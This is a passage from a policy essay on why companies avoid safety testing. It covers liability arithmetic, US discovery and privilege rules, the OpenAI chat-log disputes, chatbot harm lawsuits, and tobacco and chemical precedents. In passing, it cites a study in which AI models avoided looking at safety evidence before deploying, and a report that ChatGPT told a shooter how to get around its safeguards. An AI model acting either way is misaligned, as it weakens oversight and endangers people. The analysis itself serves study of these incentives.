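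| Unknown harm costs 50 | 10 | 9 | Yes |

Heavier penalties for companies that knew about a danger, which people often call for after a scandal, make no difference in this example because the company would fix any defect it found. Making the test free does not help either, because the company skips the test to avoid spending 40 on the fix.

A company that planned to test for the defect, hide it and leave it unfixed would do worse than one that never tested. Even if the secret never came out, it would pay 1 for the test and the same 3 in expected damages. Not testing is cheaper than hiding the result here because a good result earns the company nothing. In the earlier example, a good result raised the price by 20, so the company was willing to test and hide the bad results.

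Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was and whatever it knew. Not testing then costs the company 20, so it tests. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory disclosure makes no difference under strict liability, since buyers expect compensation anyway, and that firms still gain from learning about their risks. But this works only if victims can trace the harm to the product. A user whose depression slowly worsened over three months of conversations might never suspect the chatbot. The real equivalents of the 15 and the 100 depend largely on how the law treats harm that a firm *should* have known about, and on how easily plaintiffs can prove that it knew.

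The same arithmetic can also justify not testing. If the chance of a defect were 1%, testing and fixing would cost 1.40 on average and prevent only 1 in harm, so even a company that had to pay for all the harm would rightly skip the test.

People avoid knowledge even when no court is involved. In an experiment published in 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let players choose between two payments to themselves without showing how the choice affected another player. Players could find out for free, but many didn't look and took the larger payment. This may help explain why a manager never orders a study, though managers also have to consider budgets and legal advice.

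A firm may avoid testing because of the cost of the test itself or the cost of acting on the result. In the liability example, the test costs 1 and the fix costs 40. A cheaper test would help a firm that finds testing too expensive, but would do little for one that fears the result. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI models, which had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying something in fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. When the models avoided the evidence, the effort of retrieving it and the effect on their payoffs seemed to matter more than the duties that knowledge would create. Language models are not companies, so this is weak evidence about what firms do.

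### Reporting triggers

A reporting trigger is a rule that obliges a firm to report a specified event or risk once it has detected it. Suppose that reporting a defect costs the company in the liability example another 20 in investigations, delays and bad publicity. Testing now costs 1 + 0.2 × (40 + 20) = 13. Not testing still costs 3, because a company that hasn't detected a defect complies with the rule without reporting anything. The company will now test only if harm from an undetected defect would cost it more than 65, compared with 45 without the rule.

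Whether a firm gains by not testing depends largely on whether it can avoid detecting the event. A chatbot company can decide not to search its logs for signs of distress, but it can't easily avoid learning of a death reported in the newspapers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) gives two examples in which publicity was followed by improvement. American mines had fewer injuries after their operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. Companies that provide AI systems reduced the gaps in their error rates after an independent audit exposed those gaps. The firms couldn't have escaped bad publicity in either case simply by not looking, because mine injuries are hard to overlook and outsiders carried out the audit.

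Lawmakers can also make reporting less risky for those who do it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that the European Union handle incident reports under its AI Act with rules similar to those it uses for aviation, which require people to report incidents, don't punish them for doing so, and remove identifying details. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which would protect developers from legal consequences when they disclose a risk before they have a remedy.

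These measures may not be enough on their own. In the example, removing the entire cost of reporting lowers the cost of testing from 13 to 9, but not testing still costs 3. A duty to test, enforced by fines, could make testing the cheaper option. If the reporting cost remains, the company saves 10 by not testing, so a regulator that catches half of the companies that skip the test would need to set a fine of more than 20.

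Rewarding AI firms for reporting is further complicated because rivals also read the reports. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets defenders protect themselves, but it is also a sign that the laboratory is ahead, so a competitor may speed up its own research. Laboratories with advanced projects lose most from this and therefore withhold warnings more often. Over part of the range that Ding studies, doubling what laboratories gain from a warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival accelerate, so the rival accelerates four times as often.

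Ding's model begins after the evaluation, so it doesn't cover the choice to test. Ding cites 2026 work by Friehe and Schulte on how disclosure rules affect that choice. The model does suggest that a duty to publish gives a laboratory an extra reason not to test. The laboratory would have to publish any dangerous finding, which would alert its rival and could reduce its lead. Without the duty, it could test and keep the result to itself.

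### What pushes firms to test

These examples leave out most of the reasons companies test their products. The most ordinary reason is quality. A chatbot that invents drug doses is dangerous and does not work well, so a developer that wants a useful product will look for such errors without pressure from a regulator. Developers have less of this incentive to test for emotional dependence, because a user who can't stop talking to a chatbot may look like a satisfied customer.

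Testing can be worthwhile if business customers will pay more for a system with a clean result. In the liability example, the company saves 6 by not testing, and 80% of tests come out clean. The company therefore gains by testing if a clean result lets it charge a hospital or a bank more than 7.5 extra, since 80% of 7.5 is 6.

The strength of this pressure depends on what the customer can do about bad news. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that decides how much others can check its AI system and how much to spend on reducing harm. A business customer then decides whether to adopt the system and how closely to monitor it. In the model, the vendor allows exactly as much checking as the customer's purchasing rules require. If switching to another vendor is expensive, the customer monitors less because it could do little about what it found,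 and the vendor then spends less on preventing harm.

In a worked example with made-up values, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, falling to 37% when switching is expensive and 27% when it is cheap. With cheap switching and strong independent audits, it falls to zero. Burnat and Davidson find that penalties tied to the harm itself still work when the vendor controls the evidence. This fits the liability example, where raising the cost of unknown harm made the company test. They treat incident reports as a separate source of evidence that the vendor can't shut off, which is reasonable for harms that customers notice but not for those visible only in the vendor's logs.

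Insurers have long paid for tests. Dranove and Jin trace Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, to a bureau that fire insurers set up in 1894 to test electrical devices for a fee. An insurer that covers fire damage wants to know which fittings cause fires, but after a loss it also wants to win the lawsuit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and conceal an investigation's findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It says there is evidence of this in insurance against cyberattacks.

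*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic about the law. Drawing on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, it argues that thorough safety documentation gives firms a competitive advantage and reduces the liability of responsible developers. This is plausible for a developer that acts on what it finds, but a record of a defect that the developer ignored would help anyone suing it.

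A firm that cares about its reputation has a reason to find faults before outsiders do. In the 1960s Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* damaged the reputation of the Chevrolet Corvair. Dranove and Jin report the conventional wisdom that good reviews in *Consumer Reports* were critical to the success of Japanese cars in America in the 1970s. But concern for reputation gives a firm little reason to test for harms that no reviewer could discover.

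Staff can also push for testing, particularly those whose job is to find problems, but managers decide how much time and influence they get. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with red-teamers, who deliberately try to make AI systems misbehave. Organisations with regulatory duties often tested only as much as outside authorities required, for example by checking for words on a list of sensitive terms. Red-teaming typically began after development was complete, so any finding could mean expensive rework. One interviewee recalled "subtle directives from various leaders that our testing approach was unsustainable". Testing earlier might change the firm's calculation, because problems are often cheaper to fix before a product is finished. If the fix in the liability example cost 5 instead of 40, the company would test without any change in the law.

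## How lawsuits, privilege and deletion affect what gets recorded

In the liability example, the company paid 100 for harm from a defect it knew about, but only 15 if it had never looked for defects. The size of that gap for a real company depends largely on the rules of American lawsuits.

### What discovery can reach

If the family of a dead user sues the chatbot company in a US federal court and the judge refuses to dismiss the case, the family's lawyers can use discovery to send written questions and request documents. The company must hand over whatever is relevant, not privileged and proportionate to the needs of the case. The lawyers can also question employees under oath and require the company to prepare a witness to speak for it on listed topics. If the company refuses a request, they can ask the judge to order it to comply. A protective order often keeps the material confidential,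 so the public may see little of it before a trial.

An internal study can help the family show that the chatbot does harm, and its date and recipient list show who knew and when. If a memo on distress among heavy users reached a vice president in March and the user died in June, the company can't plausibly say that nobody had noticed. The jury can normally read the memo despite the ban on hearsay, because an employee's statement about their own work counts as the company's.

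Discovery covers only what a company has or controls. The family's experts can analyse stored conversations that the company never analysed, but the family generally can't make the company run a survey.

### What a company should have known

A company can be liable for harm from a danger it never looked for. A plaintiff who sues for negligence must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a company that didn't know of a danger can still have failed if a reasonable company would have known. Claims for failure to warn are similar. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), California's Supreme Court made manufacturers strictly liable for not warning of risks that were known or knowable from the best science of the time.

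Actual knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which a jury can add to compensation. In California, the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, and an officer, director or managing agent of the company must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. It is hard to consciously disregard a danger one has never heard of, so a memo describing the danger can expose a company to punitive damages that it might have avoided by not knowing.

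Courts have reduced the advantage of not knowing by recognising a duty to test. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court ruled that makers of asbestos insulation were held to the knowledge of an expert in their field and had to test their products. None of the makers had tested how the products affected the workers who used them. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, also says that a seller is "charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal". If courts could apply that rule perfectly, the 15 in the example would rise towards 100 and the company would test.

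In practice the plaintiff has to prove what the missing test would have shown. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a breast implant case, a California appeals court refused to recognise a separate duty to do long-term testing when the link to the plaintiff's injury depended on the unknown result of a test nobody had run. Many courts treat a failure to test only as part of a claim about bad design or missing warnings. The duty to test therefore helps plaintiffs most when somebody else has since done the study, or when the company still has logs that an expert can analyse.

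Some laws apply only to people who know a particular fact. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and took deliberate action to avoid learning of it. The main modern case is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that it had copied SEB's design, and the lawyer found no problem. The Supreme Court held that Pentalpha could not escape liability by saying that it didn't know of SEB's patent.

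Both conditions are hard to meet. If safety staff tell a manager that the chatbot is very probably making users depressed, and the manager cancels a study so that nobody can prove it, the manager probably meets them. A manager who cancels the same study in a general budget cut doesn't meet them, and neither does one who never thought about depression. *Global-Tech* concerned patents and borrowed the doctrine from criminal law, so a family suing for negligence doesn't need it. A family seeking punitive damages might use similar evidence to show conscious disregard.

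### Research that goes through lawyers

A company that wants to know about a harm without creating evidence for plaintiffs may ask its lawyers to commission the research. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), lawyers for a drug company had sent managers a questionnaire about payments to foreign officials, and the Supreme Court held that the tax authorities couldn't demand the answers. The work-product doctrine also protects material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. An opponent can still get factual material by showing that it has a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent.

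Neither rule hides the underlying facts. Plaintiffs who can't see a lawyer's report on users in distress can still request the conversations behind it and ask employees what they saw. Copying a lawyer on an email doesn't make it privileged, because courts look at why the company did the work. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a theft of customer data. The bank's law firm had overseen the report, but the judge found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report anyway for business reasons. A company can also lose privilege by sharing a document with outsiders or relying on it in its own defence, and privilege doesn't cover advice sought to further a crime or fraud.

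Because of these limits, a developer that wants to keep a study privileged has to restrict who reads it, possibly keeping it from the engineers who could fix the problem. But some developers might be afraid to run the study at all without that protection, so privilege can help a developer learn more even though it reduces what anyone else learns.

### Destroying evidence and never creating it

Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must keep relevant evidence and suspend any routine deletion that would destroy it. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic information. It applies if the company should have preserved the information, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm. The severe penalties, such as telling jurors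 to presume that the lost data were unfavourable or deciding the case against the company, require a finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the information, so even gross carelessness isn't enough.

The rule against losing or destroying evidence doesn't apply to a study that nobody ran. A company that shreds a damaging report risks losing its case, but if it never commissioned the report, it faces only the weaker duty to test.

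In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a file-sharing site that kept no logs of its users' requests. A judge in California held that data about the requests existed while they were briefly in the server's memory, and ordered the site to start keeping them. The judge did not punish the site for failing to keep them earlier.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The longest public dispute about a developer's deployment data concerns newspaper articles. The New York Times sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other news organisations brought similar cases. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, which its output logs would show. A doctor would need the same logs to count users in distress.

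In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws. On 13 May, after the plaintiffs argued that the volume of deleted chats was significant, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users or privacy laws required it to erase. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September.

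The parties also argued about how many chats OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The plaintiffs later asked for a sample of 120 million, and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample and offered to search it for conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) lists business, education and API customers as unaffected. (API customers connect their own software to OpenAI's models.)

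OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claims. The people who wrote them were not parties to the case and might still be identifiable after their names were removed. The news organisations suing OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2025) called the privacy concern a pretext. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that Wang thought three safeguards were enough: cutting tens of billions of logs to 20 million, removing identifying details, and a protective order. Conversations without any news content could also be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. OpenAI complied.

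In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI made tens of billions of consumer logs unsearchable by compressing them, destroyed almost all its API logs, and kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order. They also say OpenAI replaced more than 1.7 million conversations in the sample because of deletions and a processing error.

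The plaintiffs' most relevant allegation for safety research is that OpenAI could search its logs all along. In May 2025 OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, declared that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content, and that building one would be costly. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI had already searched for their work, that it held 78 million conversations with identifying details removed, and that it keeps recent logs in searchable 30-day tables. The public version of the motion blacks out much of the testimony behind these claims. OpenAI told the court that the copies the plaintiffs wanted came from the same pool of conversations as the sample. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI also defended the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent on discovery.

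In October OpenAI used the sampled conversations, which it had called irrelevant, as evidence that copying was rare. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises OpenAI's claim that an expert had found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, and that the plaintiffs' experts had found similarly tiny rates. At that rate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 cases. Even if copying was ten times as common in the replaced conversations, the total in the sample would rise only from 24 to about 43. Deletions before the sampling could matter more, because they affected the pool that was sampled.

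*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment at the start of November. The sanctions motion also appears to be undecided. The plaintiffs had earlier asked the court to make OpenAI produce any similar evaluations from after the lawsuit began, or at least list them as privileged. The court denied the request but left the plaintiffs free to ask again.

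The random sample of 20 million conversations would be very useful for studying distress, but doctors can't simply use it, because the court allowed access for a copyright case and under a protective order. The case does show that a developer can produce and analyse a sample of that size, although OpenAI and the plaintiffs disagree about how hard this is.

### Deletion, encryption and privacy

A company that deletes conversations after 30 days protects its users from hackers, prying employees and lawyers seeking evidence. But it can't follow one person's nightly conversations over three months. If doctors suspect a new kind of harm next year, the company won't be able to look for it in conversations more than 30 days old.

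Deletion may also bias the remaining logs, because people who delete chats or use temporary ones may be more likely to have discussed something painful. Stein drew a similar inference about copyright infringement, but nobody has used the logs in this case to measure the effect for distress.

Under a zero-retention contract, a developer agrees not to store a business customer's prompts or the model's replies. A hospital has good reasons to want this, but if it doesn't keep its own records either, nobody can later count how often the model gave patients bad advice. Discovery in the Times case left out business and API customers, and the plaintiffs say OpenAI told them it doesn't possess or control its enterprise customers' logs.

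A company that deletes conversations can still keep measurements taken from them. Before the text is deleted, software can check each conversation for signs of distress and add one to a running count if it finds any. The count reveals nothing about any particular user. It is only as accurate as the software, and checking the software requires people to read some conversations, perhaps from users who have agreed to it. Deletion alone therefore can't explain why a company has no such count.

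Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that some privacy technologies also help companies avoid legal duties. They discuss three:

- End-to-end encryption prevents a messaging company from reading its users' messages, which protects the users and saves the company the cost of answering subpoenas for the text. A chatbot on the company's servers has to read a message to answer it, but a model running on the user's phone could have a similar effect.
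- In federated learning, phones do part of the training and send back only the results, so the company never holds the raw data. In 2021 Google told the European Union that such methods would make it hard to give regulators direct access to datasets, as the draft AI Act required. The final Act doesn't explicitly exempt them.
- Synthetic data are artificial records, often written by another AI model. Companies can argue that these contain no personal data, so they need nobody's consent.

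Yew and Judge treat whether the technologies protect people as a separate question. Their evidence is about privacy and copyright law, but the same logic extends to safety evidence, since a developer that can't see its users' conversations can truthfully say that it has no record of harm. A company could end up in that position after adopting encryption purely to protect its users, so the choice of technology is weak evidence of motive. Whether the company also looked for a way to count harms without invading privacy, such as asking volunteers, is better evidence.

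### The lawsuits over harm to users

Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that more than 30 lawsuits over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users had reached American courts by the end of August 2026. Most concerned ChatGPT. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it failed to warn users of ChatGPT's dangers.

The best-known earlier case against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide filed in August 2025. OpenAI denied in its answer that ChatGPT had caused the death. In the first major case against Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product, at least for alleged defects in its design. This ruling is relevant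 to safety testing because the duty to test comes mainly from product liability law. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others before a jury heard the evidence. Kentucky has also sued Character.AI.

The largest group of suits concerns the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints in September. OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged shooter's account for gun violence eight months before the shooting, and the company had closed it without telling the police. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that its public relations side overruled them. They make part of this claim "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it is true but lack first-hand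 knowledge. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the claim about public relations false. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police.

OpenAI did scan for threats and the flag exists, so this is not a simple case of non-collection. If it had never scanned, the plaintiffs would have had to argue that it *should* have known. The shooter also opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. The "should have known" standard addresses questions such as whether a reasonable company would have found that account sooner.

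Discovery in the harm cases has so far revealed little to the public about developers' internal research. But in December 2026 a California judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* mentions an earlier Mother Jones magazine report that ChatGPT had told the shooter how to get around its own safeguards. Readers will be able to check that claim in the transcripts, which won't show how often ChatGPT has done the same for other people.

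### Discovery outside the United States

OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the Tumbler Ridge cases. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the victims, the police and much of the evidence about causes are in British Columbia, where a California court can't compel witnesses. The argument is substantial, but the evidence of what OpenAI knew is mostly in California. In British Columbia, OpenAI would still have to produce relevant documents, but the plaintiffs could normally question only one representative of the company, whereas American federal rules allow each side ten depositions without special permission.

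In England, companies in the main business courts must disclose documents they know to be damaging to their case, even if nobody asks. German courts can order a party to produce particular documents, but parties have no general right to search an opponent's files.

The European Union's new product liability directive will give injured people more help with claims over products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It applies to software, including AI, and the harm it covers includes medically recognised psychological harm. Someone with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. According to the preamble, disclosure can include new documents that the company has to compile from evidence it already has. That could include a count of distress in stored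 conversations, even if the company had never made one before.

The directive may help claimants even when the company has no evidence to compile. If technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that it is likely, the court can presume it. The company can rebut the presumption, but may want results from tests it never ran to do so.

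### Will companies stop looking?

In March 2026 Meta lost two jury trials, in New Mexico and Los Angeles, over harm to users of its social networks. Vanian (2026) wrote in CNBC's *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that the company's own research had become a liability. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said the findings seemed to contradict how Meta had portrayed itself in public. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* concludes that companies may become less willing to examine harm if courts treat their studies as liabilities.

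The worry is reasonable, but it applies more to some companies than others. As in the liability example, heavier penalties for known harm don't discourage a company from looking for defects if it would fix any it found. Large verdicts are more likely to discourage a company from looking if it expects to find a problem and leave it alone. They may also discourage an honest company that expects an ambiguous result. A survey might find more depression among heavy users without showing whether the chatbot caused it or depressed people used it more. The company wouldn't know what to fix, and a plaintiff's lawyer could still show the survey to a jury.

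This remains a prediction about AI companies, and one piece of evidence goes against it. In October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued OpenAI, the company published estimates of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit was the reason, and one publication doesn't show whether OpenAI decided against other studies.

Confirming the prediction would require evidence that a developer cancelled a study and a record of why. If the reason was fear of lawsuits, that record may well be a lawyer's advice, which is privileged. Outsiders are more likely to learn the reason from a former employee, or infer it from a pattern such as a yearly survey that stops soon after a verdict.

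## What proven cases look like: tobacco and chemicals

Outsiders can seldom read why a company decided against a safety study. The American tobacco industry is the main exception. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced a series of papers on Brown and Williamson, a cigarette maker owned by British American Tobacco. The papers were based on documents from Congress, an anonymous source and a former officer of British American Tobacco. Lawsuits later made millions more pages public. In a settlement the Justice Department announced, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds agreed to pay $6.25 million to support the country's largest online collection of tobacco documents.

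### Animal research at Philip Morris

In the 1950s and 1960s, the big American cigarette companies reportedly had an understanding not to do certain biological research on smoking, such as exposing animals to smoke, in their own laboratories. The companies denied it, but Helmut Wakeham, a vice-president of Philip Morris, referred to such a "gentleman's agreement" in a 1968 memo on the need for biological research, and added that some companies seemed to be ignoring it. Philip Morris had relied on reports of other people's studies, which often reached it only after publication. Some of its staff now wanted to "obtain our own facts and data in biological systems".

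In 1970 Joseph Cullman, who ran Philip Morris, wrote that contracting out research in Europe was "relatively lacking in risk and unattractive repercussions in this country". He was most likely thinking of lawsuits and regulators. The company bought a laboratory in Cologne the next year.

These papers show that someone asked for the research, that it was feasible, and that the head of Philip Morris didn't want it done in America. The company did get data in Germany, so this isn't strictly a case of non-collection. R.J. Reynolds came closer to one in 1970, when it shut its biological laboratory and dismissed all 26 staff.

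The companies said publicly that smokers would trust outside scientists more than company employees. That is a legitimate reason not to do research in-house, if the outside scientists are free to study what matters.

### What the industry paid for instead

In 1954 the heads of the largest tobacco companies set up a committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund outside scientists. John Hill, who ran a public relations firm, had convinced them that it was better to support science than to shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Tobacco Tactics' *Targeting Health Professionals* reports that much of the funded research concerned the basic science of cancer rather than the harms of tobacco. That research was worthwhile, but smokers learned little from it about whether cigarettes were dangerous.

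Lawyers played a large part in choosing the studies. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), the federal government's fraud case against the industry, Judge Kessler described joint research that company executives and lawyers directed, some of it through "Lawyers' Special Accounts". In 1965 a Yale medical professor asked the council's lawyer for money to study data indicating that cancers were clinically no worse in smokers than in other patients. Taylor reports in *Tobacco Lawyers and the Case For Cover-up Reform* that, from 1964, a committee of the companies' top in-house lawyers took control of finding seemingly independent scientists to do research and testify.

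The lawyers also worried about what the companies' own scientists wrote down. In 1970 an outside lawyer, David Hardy, warned Brown and Williamson that comments suggesting its staff believed smoking caused disease were a litigation risk. Guardino and Daynard, in *Tobacco industry lawyers as "disease vectors"*, searched the industry's files and found that lawyers had vetted in-house research, told scientists not to publish potentially damaging results, and tried to bring sensitive documents under legal privilege.

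*Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits* (Hanauer, Bero and colleagues, 1995) examines how Brown and Williamson's lawyers responded to the threat of such suits. Kendrick Wells, one of the lawyers, wrote in a 1985 memo that he had advised that research staff box up certain biological studies as "deadwood" and make no notes or lists. The company would then consider shipping the boxes to its parent in Britain.

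Wells's memo is evidence of suppression, since the studies existed. Most of the record on nicotine is also evidence of suppression. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995) reports that employees of Brown and Williamson and its parent researched nicotine from 1962 to 1984. In 1963 Brown and Williamson's general counsel wrote privately that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

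Sometimes a company both suppressed results and prevented new ones. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, researchers at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company had them withdraw a paper that a journal had accepted, and in 1984 it closed their laboratory.

The tobacco industry could create doubt without hiding studies or leaving them undone. It sent a free magazine to tens of thousands of doctors, and a consultant for Hill's firm advised that the most important stories for it were those that cast doubt on smoking as a cause of disease. The suggested headlines included "Controversy!" and "Unknowns!"

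*DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009) quotes the court's overall finding that the companies "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" to protect themselves in lawsuits and avoid regulation. Only "terminated" describes not collecting data. Tobacco is therefore a much stronger precedent for companies that study a risk and hide the results than for companies that never study it.

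### Chemicals that nobody tested

Cigarette makers couldn't keep the public ignorant by refusing to do research, because epidemiologists could ask people with and without lung cancer whether they smoked. But hardly anyone can say which industrial solvents they breathed in 1975, so if the maker of a solvent doesn't test it, probably nobody will.

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argues that American courts reward companies for not testing their products. A person with cancer who sues a chemical company must produce scientific research showing that the chemical can cause the disease. If the company did no research, there is usually none to produce, and Wagner calls the resulting protection from liability "immunity for ignorance". If the company did test and found a risk, it has supplied the plaintiff's evidence. In terms of the liability example, a company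 pays close to nothing for unknown harm.

Some states protect a company whose testing was as good as the science of its time allowed. Wagner doubts this reassures anyone, because plaintiffs usually choose where to sue. If a jury decides the testing fell slightly short, the company loses the protection and its own bad results count against it.

Wagner separates what science can't find out from what nobody has paid to find out. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, a laboratory would need three million exposed animals, as the rule of three implies, and three million more for comparison. But in 1984 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, listed 33 practical laboratory tests and considered one or two of them enough for a first screening. It also estimated how much was known about the chemicals then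 in use:

| Type of chemical | Number | Tests generally required before sale? | Enough data for at least a partial health assessment | No toxicity data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their other ingredients | 1,815 | Yes | 36% | 25% |
| Pesticides and their other ingredients | 3,350 | Yes | 34% | 38% |
| Food additives | 8,627 | Yes | 19% | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 3,410 | No | 16% | 56% |
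| Other chemicals in commerce | 48,523 | No | 11% | 79% |

In a footnote, Wagner says that 94% of pesticides had enough data for a partial assessment. This seems to be a slip, since the figure in the council's chart is 34% of all pesticide ingredients, which is 94% of the 36% that had at least minimal data. The corrected gap between regulated and unregulated chemicals is smaller but still large. Some of the gap may have nothing to do with the law, since a drug company has to study what its product does to the body to have a product at all.

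Cost alone doesn't explain the gaps in testing well. A full study of whether a chemical caused cancer or birth defects cost $300,000 to $700,000 in 1982, which is a lot for a chemical with small sales. Yet chemicals made at a rate of at least a million pounds a year were no better tested than those made in smaller amounts.

Wagner concludes that manufacturers rationally chose ignorance. The figures prove that thousands of feasible tests were missing, which fits this conclusion but would also fit plain neglect. They can't show whether a particular manager wanted the tests to be missing. Wagner cites a study of nine companies by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who found that safety could end up being no department's responsibility, with senior managers wrongly assuming that somebody had done the tests. A company that pays for a test also can't stop its rivals from using the result.

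### How the 1976 law kept regulators waiting

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order a company to test a chemical only after finding that existing data were insufficient and that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or reach people or the environment in substantial amounts. The EPA therefore needed some of the evidence that tests provide before it could demand tests on grounds of risk. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that the law generally put the costly and slow work of obtaining data on the EPA. By 1989 the agency had received complete test data for six chemicals.

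The law also required companies to tell the EPA if they obtained information that a chemical posed a substantial risk. A company that did so could expect demands for more tests or limits on sales. Wagner (2004) describes this as using additional regulation to penalise those who assess their own harms.

In 1998 the EPA counted the basic data available on chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities of at least a million pounds a year. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Closing Data Gaps* reports that 43% of these chemicals had no toxicity information and 7% had a full set of basic data. The EPA counted only data available to the public, so a test that a company had run but not released would also count as missing. The figures therefore don't precisely measure how many tests were never run, though they are often cited that way.

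The study helped prompt a voluntary programme in which companies "sponsored" chemicals and promised to supply the basic data. According to EPA's *Basic Information*, they had sponsored more than 2,200 by June 2007, including over 860 through international efforts. This is good evidence that the work had been feasible all along. But the final data were due in 2004, and more than two and a half years later Environmental Defense Fund's *High Hopes, Low Marks* described the programme as "limping toward the finish line". Because the programme was voluntary, the EPA avoided the difficult findings that the law required, but it had little power over companies that were late or sent poor data.

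### Testing as a condition of sale

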